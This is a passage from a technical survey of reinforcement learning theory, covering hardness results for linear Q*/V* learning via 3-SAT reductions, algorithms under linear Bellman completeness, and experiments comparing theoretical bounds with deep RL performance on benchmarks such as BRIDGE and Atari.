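This result applies to OLIVE's search, not to the learning problems themselves, since tabular processes have well-known polynomial-time learners. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, VALOR, needs only polynomially many oracle calls when a few hidden states generate the observations and the transitions between them are deterministic. It explores the hidden states depth first. When it reaches a new one, it computes the highest and lowest average values that functions consistent with its data assign to the observations there. If the two agree, the data determine the state's value, and VALOR does not explore further from there.

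VALOR needs more episodes than the earlier algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues for the same setting. With at most M hidden states per step, VALOR's bound is of order M³H⁸A/ε⁵, and the earlier algorithm's is of order MA²H⁶/ε³. For M = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, these are 4 × 10¹⁶ and 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring logarithms.

### A logical formula as a decision process

Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can efficiently learn all linear Q*/V* problems unless NP = RP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering yes, and most researchers believe that it is smaller than NP. The theorem is stronger than a proof that one algorithm's search is hard, because another algorithm might avoid that search.

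The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a decision process. The formula has v true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value. It has either exactly one satisfying assignment, w*, or none. If w* exists, the process works as follows.

1. Each state records an assignment w, written as v entries of 1 or −1, and the number of steps so far, l. The first assignment is −1 everywhere.
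2. In each state, the three actions flip the three variables of the first clause that w violates. Since w* satisfies this clause, it differs from w in at least one of them, so some action always brings the learner one flip closer to w*.
3. The episode ends when the learner reaches w* or after H steps, and only then pays a reward. The reward is 1 with probability

g(l, w) = ( 1 − (l + dist(w, w*)) / (H + v) )^r,

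where dist counts the variables on which w and w* differ, and r is a whole number that sets the difficulty.

A correct flip adds 1 to l and subtracts 1 from the distance, which leaves g unchanged, while a wrong flip lowers g. The best policy makes only correct flips, so V* equals g(l, w) in every state. The distance equals (v − ⟨w, w*⟩)/2, so g is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w*. This makes g linear in the products of up to r of these entries, and there are at most 2v^r such products. The products are the unknown weights, and their coefficients are the features, which the learner can compute from w and l. Each action leads to one fixed next state, so Q* is linear in the same way.

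Kane and colleagues set H = v^r. For large v, the optimal value at the start is at least 1/2, but an episode that fails to find w* earns a reward with probability at most v^{r−r²}. A learner would need about (d/2)^{r−1} such episodes to see one reward. With v = 100 and r = 4, there are d = 2 × 10⁸ features and the probability is at most 10⁻²⁴.

Suppose some algorithm could learn every linear Q*/V* model in time d^q. With r = 8q, it would almost never receive a nonzero reward at the last step. We could therefore run it on a formula without knowing w*, computing the transitions and features from the formula and always returning 0 as the last reward. Any policy within 1/4 of optimal must reach w*, so the algorithm would solve the formula. Valiant and Vazirani proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for formulas with at most one solution implies NP = RP.

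Kane and colleagues extend the proof to two actions by replacing each three-way choice with two binary ones, which at most squares the number of features, up to a constant.

The theorem is consistent with BiLin-UCB's polynomial bound on episodes, because the formula determines w* and a learner with unlimited computing time could find it without playing any episodes. But the theorem means that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can cover all bilinear classes, or all problems with low Q-type Bellman rank, since linear Q*/V* models belong to both families. The difficulty depends on random rewards. If both rewards and transitions are deterministic, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm solves the problem in time of order dH.

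### An exponential bound that has lost its premise

In 2023, Kane and colleagues obtained a much larger lower bound from a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^{cv}. Under it, linear Q*/V* with three actions and deterministic transitions takes time of order

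exp( min(d, H)^{1/4} ),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known algorithms take about exp(min(d, √H)).

This bound requires the reward at the last step to be exponentially small in v. With the 2022 reward function, that would require a high-degree polynomial and therefore too many features. The 2023 process instead divides the episode into rounds of v steps, and each step uses up one variable for the rest of the round. As long as some violated clause contains only unused variables, the learner has to flip one of them. Once no such clause is left, it can flip or keep each remaining variable.

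The probability of a reward is a product of one factor per round, and each factor shrinks as the number of flips in its round grows. If many rounds pass without success, the product is of order e^{−cv} for some constant c. The optimal value still has a low degree in w*, because the best policy corrects every variable by the end of the next round, so w* affects only two factors. With factors of degree 2, about 2v⁴ features are enough, and H is also proportional to v⁴.

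Every round must force many flips, so the proof starts from a formula in which each variable appears in at most b clauses. The formula is either satisfiable or has at least a fraction ρ of its clauses violated under every assignment. The episode ends as soon as the learner's assignment violates less than a fraction ρ of the clauses, since the formula must then be satisfiable. Until then, each round forces at least ρv/b flips.

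In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that decide 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^{O(n log log n/√log n)}. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its randomised form, so the 2023 bound assumed something false. The bound may still be true, because its proof turns fast learners into fast 3-SAT algorithms and not the other way round. The 2022 paper's theorem excluding polynomial time is unaffected, because it assumes only NP ≠ RP, but the paper also contains a bound of about d^{log d/log log d} that relied on the refuted hypothesis.

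### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the refuted hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker one that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. This hypothesis states that, for every constant η > 0, no algorithm decides all formulas of length L in time 2^{L^{1−η}}. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because n log log n/√log n is larger than n^{1−η} for all large n.

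Brunner and colleagues give a rule for transferring lower bounds. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of another problem, of size N at most about (n + m)^b. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, that problem has no algorithm with running time 2^{O(N^{1/b−η})}, for any constant η > 0, because such an algorithm would decide the formula in time about 2^{(n+m)^{1−bη}}. The old hypothesis would have ruled out 2^{o(N^{1/b})}, so a typical lower bound still holds with a slightly smaller exponent.

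The examples that Brunner and colleagues work through come from logic, graph theory and geometry, and none is about reinforcement learning. To re-derive the 2023 bound from their hypothesis, one would have to recheck three steps:

- **Randomised learners.** The bound covers randomised algorithms, so it needs a randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues state one and prove the transfer rule for it.
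- **The special formulas.** They also prove that it is hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those that always leave a constant fraction of clauses violated. The 2023 proof needs the limit of b clauses per variable as well. A standard way to get it is to give each clause its own copy of a variable and to add clauses that force the copies to agree. Those extra clauses must be arranged so that an assignment gains little by letting the copies differ.
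- **The simulated process.** The transfer rule covers reductions that write out a whole instance, but the decision process has exponentially many states. The reduction computes each state only when the learner asks for it and replaces the rewards at the last step with zeros. This argument relies only on those rewards being of order e^{−cv}, so it should work for any learner that runs much faster than e^{cv}.

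If all three steps hold, the randomised hypothesis rules out learners with running time exp(min(d, H)^{1/4−η}) for every constant η > 0. Brunner and colleagues also describe a sharper proposal by Li, which excludes algorithms with running time 2^{L/(log L)^c} and remains open for c ≥ 1/2. Under that proposal, the 2023 bound should hold up to logarithmic factors, because its proof loses only such factors.

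The d^{log d/log log d} bound should also keep its form, because a smaller power of v in the exponent changes only the constant in front of log d/log log d. Proving it would need a new argument that formulas with at most one solution are hard, since the existing argument assumes the old hypothesis.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study an assumption that is stronger than a linear Q* but weaker than linear values for every policy. The learner has a simulator and a set Π of policies whose value functions are all linear in d known features, and it must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in Π. They prove that this problem is computationally hard for two kinds of Π. When Π contains the greedy policies of linear functions of a second feature map, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard, and this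 result holds.

When Π contains softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score, their lower bound is about exp(d^{1/3}). This bound has also lost its premise, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their proof also starts from 3-SAT formulas with a gap between the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases, so the same steps need rechecking, and the exponent is probably d^{1/3−η}. If the values of all policies are linear, polynomial-time algorithms exist that use a simulator.

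| Problem | Excluded running time | Hypothesis | Does the premise hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Q*/V* | polynomial in d | NP ≠ RP | yes |
| Linear Q*/V* | about d^{log d/log log d} | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | no |
| Linear Q*/V* | about exp(min(d, H)^{1/4}) | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | no |
| Linear values for a set of greedy policies | polynomial in d and H | P ≠ NP | yes |
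| Linear values for a set of softmax policies | about exp(d^{1/3}) | randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | no |

### Bonuses in linear processes

Linear processes, whose transition probabilities have the form ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, do have a polynomial-time learner, least-squares value iteration with bonuses (LSVI-UCB). Before each episode, it works backwards from step H. At each step it fits weights ŵₕ to the rewards plus the estimated values of the next states, and sets

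Q̂ₕ(s, a) = min{ ⟨ŵₕ, φₕ(s, a)⟩ + β√(φₕ(s, a)ᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ φₕ(s, a)), H }.

The square-root term is the bonus, which is large for feature directions that earlier episodes rarely visited. β makes the bonus at least as large as the regression error. The estimates are therefore optimistic in every state, and the algorithm only has to solve H least-squares problems per episode instead of searching F.

The regressions are accurate because, for any function V of the next state, the expected value is

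Σ ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), Σ μ(s′)V(s′)⟩,

which is linear in φ whatever V is. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees this only when V(s′) is the maximum of a linear function over actions, which is why ELEANOR avoids bonuses. In the ten-step process with the features m (lefts so far, including the current action) and 1, suppose that Σ is the identity matrix and β = 1. The bonus at the next step is then at most √((m + 1)² + 1). This is 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16 for m = 0, 1 and 2, and these three values do not lie on a line.

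Cutting the estimates off at H causes the same problem. Without the cut-off, the bonus at each step has to exceed the sum of all later bonuses by a factor polynomial in d, so the first bonus grows to d^{O(H)}.

### Linear completeness with few actions

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm, PSDP-UCB, still uses a bonus, but builds it from functions that the Bellman operator maps to linear functions under Bellman completeness. These include maxₐ ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ for any weight vector w, as well as averages and differences of such functions. The construction starts with the average of maxₐ ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩ over w drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σₕ⁻¹. Like the usual bonus, this average is large in states where the actions differ in rarely visited directions.

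To limit the size of the bonus without a cut-off, they combine three maxima:

maxₐ ⟨u₁, φ(s, a)⟩ + maxₐ ⟨u₂, φ(s, a)⟩ − maxₐ ⟨u₁ + u₂, φ(s, a)⟩.

Here u₁ is a rarely visited direction multiplied by a large number, and u₂ is a well-visited direction. Suppose there are two actions whose values differ by D₁ under u₁ and by D₂ under u₂. If D₁ and D₂ have opposite signs, the expression equals the smaller of |D₁| and |D₂|. For example, it is 1 when D₁ = 100 and D₂ = −1. Adding the versions with reversed signs covers the remaining cases.

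With more actions the construction becomes more complicated, and both the number of episodes and the running time are of order (HdA/ε)^{O(A)}. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this would be 4 × 10⁶ for two actions and 10⁴⁰ for ten, even if the exponent were exactly A. Golowich and Moitra allow random transitions but assume a bound on the length of the weight vectors. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on A is necessary.

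### Linear completeness with deterministic transitions

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* drops the limit on the number of actions and the bound on the weights, but requires deterministic transitions. Starting states and rewards may be random. The algorithm explores by adding random noise to its fitted weights. For the future value, it adds noise only in directions orthogonal to the features already observed at that step.

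With deterministic transitions, the estimated value of the next state contains no noise, so the regression is exact for every feature vector in the span of the data, and adding noise there would serve no purpose. Outside the span, the added noise has to be large, and its size can grow exponentially with the horizon. But episodes can leave the span at most dH times in all, because each time one does so at some step, the span at that step gains a dimension. The algorithm needs about d⁴H³/ε² episodes when each reward is at most 1. For d = H = 10 and ε = 1 this is 10⁷, compared with 10⁶ for ELEANOR.

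The drawback is that the regression must keep the fitted function within a fixed range on all states and actions. To check this, the algorithm relies on an oracle that finds the state-action pair that maximises ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ over the whole process, whereas LSVI-UCB only has to compare the actions available in one state. If the states are images, the oracle would have to search all possible images.

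Mhammedi and colleagues remove the need for this oracle. Their algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by enumeration if there are finitely many actions. For each step h in turn, it explores as follows.

1. It keeps a subspace of the feature directions it has found at step h, empty at first, and a list of policies that reach them.
2. It picks a direction θ orthogonal to the subspace and invents a reward that is ⟨φₕ(s, a), θ⟩ at step h and zero before. Using data from the policies it has listed for earlier steps, it finds the policy that maximises this reward by fitted Q-iteration, and does the same for −θ.
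3. It runs both policies. If the features fall outside the subspace in more than a small fraction of the episodes, it adds the more successful policy to the list and one new direction to the subspace, and returns to the previous step.
4. If this fails for every direction in a basis of the orthogonal complement, it moves on to step h + 1.

The subspace can grow at most d times. Since the invented reward and the transitions are deterministic, fitted Q-iteration is exact on the directions the data cover. The resulting policy therefore maximises the reward from almost every starting state at once, not just on average. If this policy rarely leaves the subspace, no other policy can leave it much more often.

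The learner must also be able to find a new direction again in fresh data. Of any n + 1 vectors in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of the others. By symmetry, the last of n + 1 random draws lies outside the span of the first n with probability at most d/(n + 1), a bound of 1% for d = 10 and n = 999.

For each step, the algorithm also computes d policies whose average features can be combined, with coefficients between −2 and 2, to approximate the average features of any policy. It runs these policies to estimate the weights of the reward function. This is the only part of the algorithm where noise in the rewards matters. It then plans with the estimated rewards as if they were exact, again by fitted Q-iteration. Estimating the rewards takes at least on the order of d⁵H³/ε² episodes, which is 10⁸ for d = H = 10 and ε = 1.

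The argument fails when transitions are random, because the regressions are no longer exact and errors in the directions found at one step can grow at later steps. In some other models, learners control this growth by ignoring states that no policy reaches often, but removing such states from a linear complete process can destroy its completeness. In July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues still described the general problem, with random transitions and many actions, as open.

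### Linear values for every policy

Adding a feature can break linear completeness, but not the assumption that the value function Q^π of every policy is linear. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that learns from episodes alone under this assumption, again with deterministic transitions and with random rewards and starting states.

Lattimore and colleagues' method for this assumption improves its policy in rounds. Each improvement makes the old data out of date, because the recorded rewards came from a different policy. With a simulator, the learner can return to the same states and collect new rewards. Without a simulator, and with random starting states, it may never visit the same state twice.

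Ke and colleagues avoid this by fixing the policy in states where the data determine every action's value to within a given tolerance. They call a state-action pair covered if it meets this condition. In each state, the learner takes an uncovered action if there is one. Otherwise it takes the greedy action and never changes its choice there. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. Every later choice is fixed, so the total reward from that step onwards remains a valid sample of the action's value even if the policy changes in other states. The learner adds this sample to its data and discards the rest of the episode.

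The total loss over T episodes is of order dH³√T, so about d²H⁶/ε² episodes are enough. That is 10⁸ episodes for d = H = 10 and ε = 1. The dependence on d and T is optimal because it matches the lower bound for linear bandits, the case H = 1. For random transitions, the known algorithms for linear Q^π either need a simulator or have no efficient implementation.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Transitions | Number of actions | What the learner must find |
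|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | linear process | random | any | best action in a state |
| PSDP-UCB | linear completeness, bounded weights | random | few | best action in a state |
| Noise in unexplored directions | linear completeness | deterministic | any | best state-action pair in the whole process |
| Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm | linear completeness | deterministic | any | best action in a state |
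| Frozen Policy Iteration | linear Q^π for every policy | deterministic | any | best and least explored actions in a state |

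## Do the assumptions and bounds match what happens in experiments?

A guarantee applies to a problem only if its assumptions hold there. Steier points out that a designer can rarely verify Bellman completeness in advance, and the other assumptions are no easier to check in full. But most of them have consequences that an experiment can measure, so experiments can at least show that an assumption fails.

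### How to test an assumption

Researchers can test whether a network class is nearly complete by choosing a function f from it, calculating its Bellman update at many states and actions, training a second network of the same shape to match the update, and measuring the remaining error. A simulator makes this easy, because averaging over many sampled next states gives the update almost exactly. With only one next state per transition, the loss also includes noise in the targets, but this noise cancels in a comparison of two networks fitted to the same targets. If a much larger network reaches a lower loss on fresh data, and both trained well, the difference is error that the smaller network could not avoid.

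The error for any single f is only a lower bound on the inherent Bellman error 𝓘, because another member of the class may be worse. For each r, the incompleteness function from *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* considers only functions whose own Bellman error is at most r. It gives the largest error that remains when the class approximates their Bellman updates as closely as it can. This value never exceeds r, because each function is itself a candidate for approximating its own update.

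One can estimate the Bellman rank by sampling n hypotheses, running the greedy policy of each, and estimating the n × n matrix of average Bellman errors at every step. The number of singular values above the sampling noise is an estimate of the rank. In a fully deterministic process, one episode per policy gives a whole row of Q-type errors without noise. A high estimate is stronger evidence than a low one, because a test with 100 hypotheses cannot detect a rank above 100. Dong, Peng, Wang and Zhou, in *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (2019), call low Bellman rank "largely a theoretically motivated assumption", although they list grid worlds and linear-quadratic control among the problems that satisfy it. None of the experiments described below estimated this matrix.

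A dataset's concentrability coefficient is easy to calculate in a small decision process. For linear features, *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) bounds a related coefficient by the square root of the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ along the policy's path, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data. Estimating the policy's average requires running the policy, so a learner with only a fixed dataset cannot do it for the unknown optimal policy.

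A small Bellman error on the data does not guarantee accurate value estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of an engine with low or high mileage, which the owner can keep or replace. The policy being evaluated replaces the engine at high mileage, but the data do not include that choice. If the learner overestimates the value of this missing state-action pair by 10, its values for the other three pairs can have zero Bellman error and still be 7.36 to 9.00 too high. The discount factor is 0.9, so an overestimate of 10 becomes 9 at a pair that always leads to the missing one.

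### Where Q-learning with neural networks goes wrong

One reading of the experiments is that violating the theory's assumptions makes Q-learning unreliable. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) tested this in eight small environments, including grid worlds and a discretised pendulum, where Q* and every Bellman update can be computed exactly. For networks of several sizes, it compared the closest approximation to Q* within the class with the function that fitted Q-iteration reached. It used exact updates on all state-action pairs, so sampling error could not cause a gap between the two.

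Small networks often had a large gap, which Fu and colleagues describe as roughly the inherent Bellman error. They attribute it to the class having to represent every function on the way to the solution as well as the solution itself, as completeness requires. Large networks did much better. They overfitted, but this did less harm than using a class that was too small.

Fu and colleagues also found that weighting the regression by distributions with broader coverage, such as a mixture of all past policies, generally gave higher returns. Returns had little relation to how much the distribution changed between iterations, although researchers often blame this change for instability. Values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments.

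These results do not determine how large a network should be. The economics survey reports that larger networks diverge more often than smaller ones, and that networks trained on their own predictions gradually lose effective rank, as fewer neurons contribute distinct directions. A larger function class may therefore be closer to Bellman complete but less stable to train.

### Algorithms from the theory on harder tasks

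OLIVE's search is NP-hard, so the algorithms run on harder tasks avoid it. Song and colleagues' Hy-Q starts from an offline dataset. In each round it runs the greedy policy for its current Q-function, adds the new transitions to the dataset, and repeats fitted Q-iteration on all the data. The only computation is least squares. The guarantee assumes a Bellman-complete function class, low bilinear rank and offline data that cover a good policy. Hy-Q doesn't need optimism, because the offline data limit the errors on the good policy's states and the online data limit the errors on the learner's own states. These errors are the two terms in the earlier bound on the loss.

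Song and colleagues first tested Hy-Q on a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions. Each step has three hidden states, which the learner sees only through high-dimensional observations. One wrong action makes the best reward unreachable, so random actions obtain it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Given 500,000 offline transitions, Hy-Q solved the task within 25 million online transitions. BRIEE, an online algorithm that also has a guarantee, needed five to ten times as much data as Hy-Q used in total. CQL, a standard offline method, failed when the offline data contained the right states but random actions. Song and colleagues explain that with such data CQL reduces to fitted Q-iteration, which fails unless the data cover every state and action.

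The lock's Bellman rank is at most 3, so for ε = 0.1 OLIVE's bound is 9 × 10⁹ episodes, or 9 × 10¹¹ transitions, even without constants and the factor ln|F|. BRIEE, which had no offline data, needed at most about 250 million transitions in experiments, over 3,000 times fewer.

The second task was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Hy-Q received 100,000 offline transitions, either from a policy that scores about 6,400 points or from mixtures of that policy with a random one. It needed less than a tenth of the online data of RND, an exploration method designed for games like this one, and was the only method to do well when half the offline data were random. This version of Hy-Q differed more from the one in the theorem. It replaced exact regression with small gradient steps, and the fixed horizon with discounting and a periodically updated target network. This success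 does not show that the network class was Bellman complete.

*Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to train features. If a linear class is complete, the Bellman updates of all its members lie in a d-dimensional space, so the method trains features to span the updates of many weight vectors at once. It then explores by adding random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions the data rarely cover, and acting greedily.

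They tested the method on 55 Atari games for 100 million steps, with ten runs per setting. A score of 1 is human level.

| Agent | Mean score, all games | Mean score, hard exploration games |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| DQN with the new features | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| DQN with the new features and noise | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| R2D2, a stronger agent with memory | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| R2D2 with the new features and noise | 3.53 | 0.61 |

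With ordinary DQN features, the noise raised the score only from 1.62 to 1.73, so combining the features and the noise raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains. For R2D2, the gain over all games is about as large as the reported uncertainty of 0.2.

Several parts of this method are heuristics. Nabati and colleagues average over random weights close to the current ones instead of taking the worst case over all weight vectors, and they had to tune the spread of these weights carefully. They also replace a strict orthogonality constraint with a penalty. They compare game scores, so their results support training for completeness but don't show that 𝓘 became small.

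### Easy problems that worst-case bounds miss

The other reading is that worst-case bounds leave out whatever makes common problems easy. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) provides the main evidence for this. It introduced BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments from Atari, the video-game benchmark Procgen and the grid worlds of MiniGrid, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan listed every state in each environment, so they could compute exact optimal values and several sample-complexity bounds. They then ran DQN and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, for five million steps each.

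In 104 of the 155 environments, acting greedily on the Q-function of the policy that chooses actions at random is optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The simplest algorithm that exploits this property is GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random actions to the end of the episode, and averages the reward over m such episodes. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves to the next step. This takes H²Aᵏm environment steps. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m, so the step count is H² times A to the power of the effective horizon. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 1.8 × 10⁸ steps, compared with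 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The table shows how well each bound predicted the number of samples PPO used. The correlation measures how well a bound ranks environments by difficulty, and the factor is the median ratio between the bound and the observed number of samples.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical factor | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
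|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about H·A^H/2 | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random actions to visit every state-action pair | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window, which ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 10⁵ | 75% |
| Strategic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's observed use | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

PPO succeeded in 61% of the environments, so the worst-case bound barely improves on always predicting success. The bound for strategic exploration, which depends on the number of states S, has about the right size but ranks the environments poorly. PPO and DQN explore at random instead. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compute a Bellman rank or bilinear dimension, so their comparison is evidence against bounds in S but not direct evidence against the structural conditions.

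The effective horizon was less successful at predicting the benefit of extra rewards that guide the learner. In 77 altered MiniGrid tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in sample use was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning-window bound, it was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

GORP relies on returning to exactly the same state, which random transitions usually prevent. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces GORP's averages with regression. Its algorithm, SQIRL, fits the random policy's Q-function and then applies k − 1 rounds of fitted Q-iteration, so errors can compound only over these few rounds rather than the whole horizon. For general function classes, the bound on the number of samples contains a factor of 5ᵏ, which is at most 3,125 for the values used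 in the paper (k ≤ 5).

Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE environments random by repeating the previous action with probability 25%. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed on. SQIRL's count overstates how well it would do on a new problem, because they searched for the best values of its parameters k and m in each environment separately.

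*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves the same property in a tree model of language-model reasoning. Each path through the tree is a written solution to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is always optimal in such a tree. An action's Q-value is the probability that a random continuation succeeds, which is positive exactly when some correct answer lies below it, so the greedy policy never leaves the paths to a correct answer. The proof requires that rewards take only two values. If going left leads to rewards of 1 and 0 and going right to 0.6 and 0.6, the random averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the greedy policy goes right and misses the reward of 1.

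The ROVER algorithm raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 28.8% to 48.4%, compared with 41.1% for the best standard method. With a four-billion-parameter model, its lead was only 1.2 points. These results are weak evidence for the theorem because ROVER does not sample random text, which almost never solves a maths problem. Instead, it collects answers from the current model, represents Q-values as changes in the model's log-probabilities, and gives every token the reward of the whole answer.

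*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) argues that deep algorithms approximate a policy obtained by conditioning a sequence model on success, which may explain the link between the random policy and deep reinforcement learning. In the paper's small deterministic environments, these conditioned policies were often least consistent where the effective horizon was large.

Comparisons of how many samples algorithms use in practice also depend on the interaction budget. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compares algorithms on Atari after 100,000 interactions and after 200 million frames, and finds that rankings at one scale do not carry over to the other. The correlations on BRIDGE were measured with a budget of five million steps and might change with a larger one.

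Neither interpretation holds for every problem. In a tree with A actions per step, horizon H and a single rewarded leaf, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is optimal, but the correct first action has a value of only A^{−(H−1)} under that policy. The effective horizon is then about as long as the full one, and the worst-case bound is accurate. The combination lock is similarly hard for a learner that explores at random, and there the low rank that the theory assumes makes learning possible.
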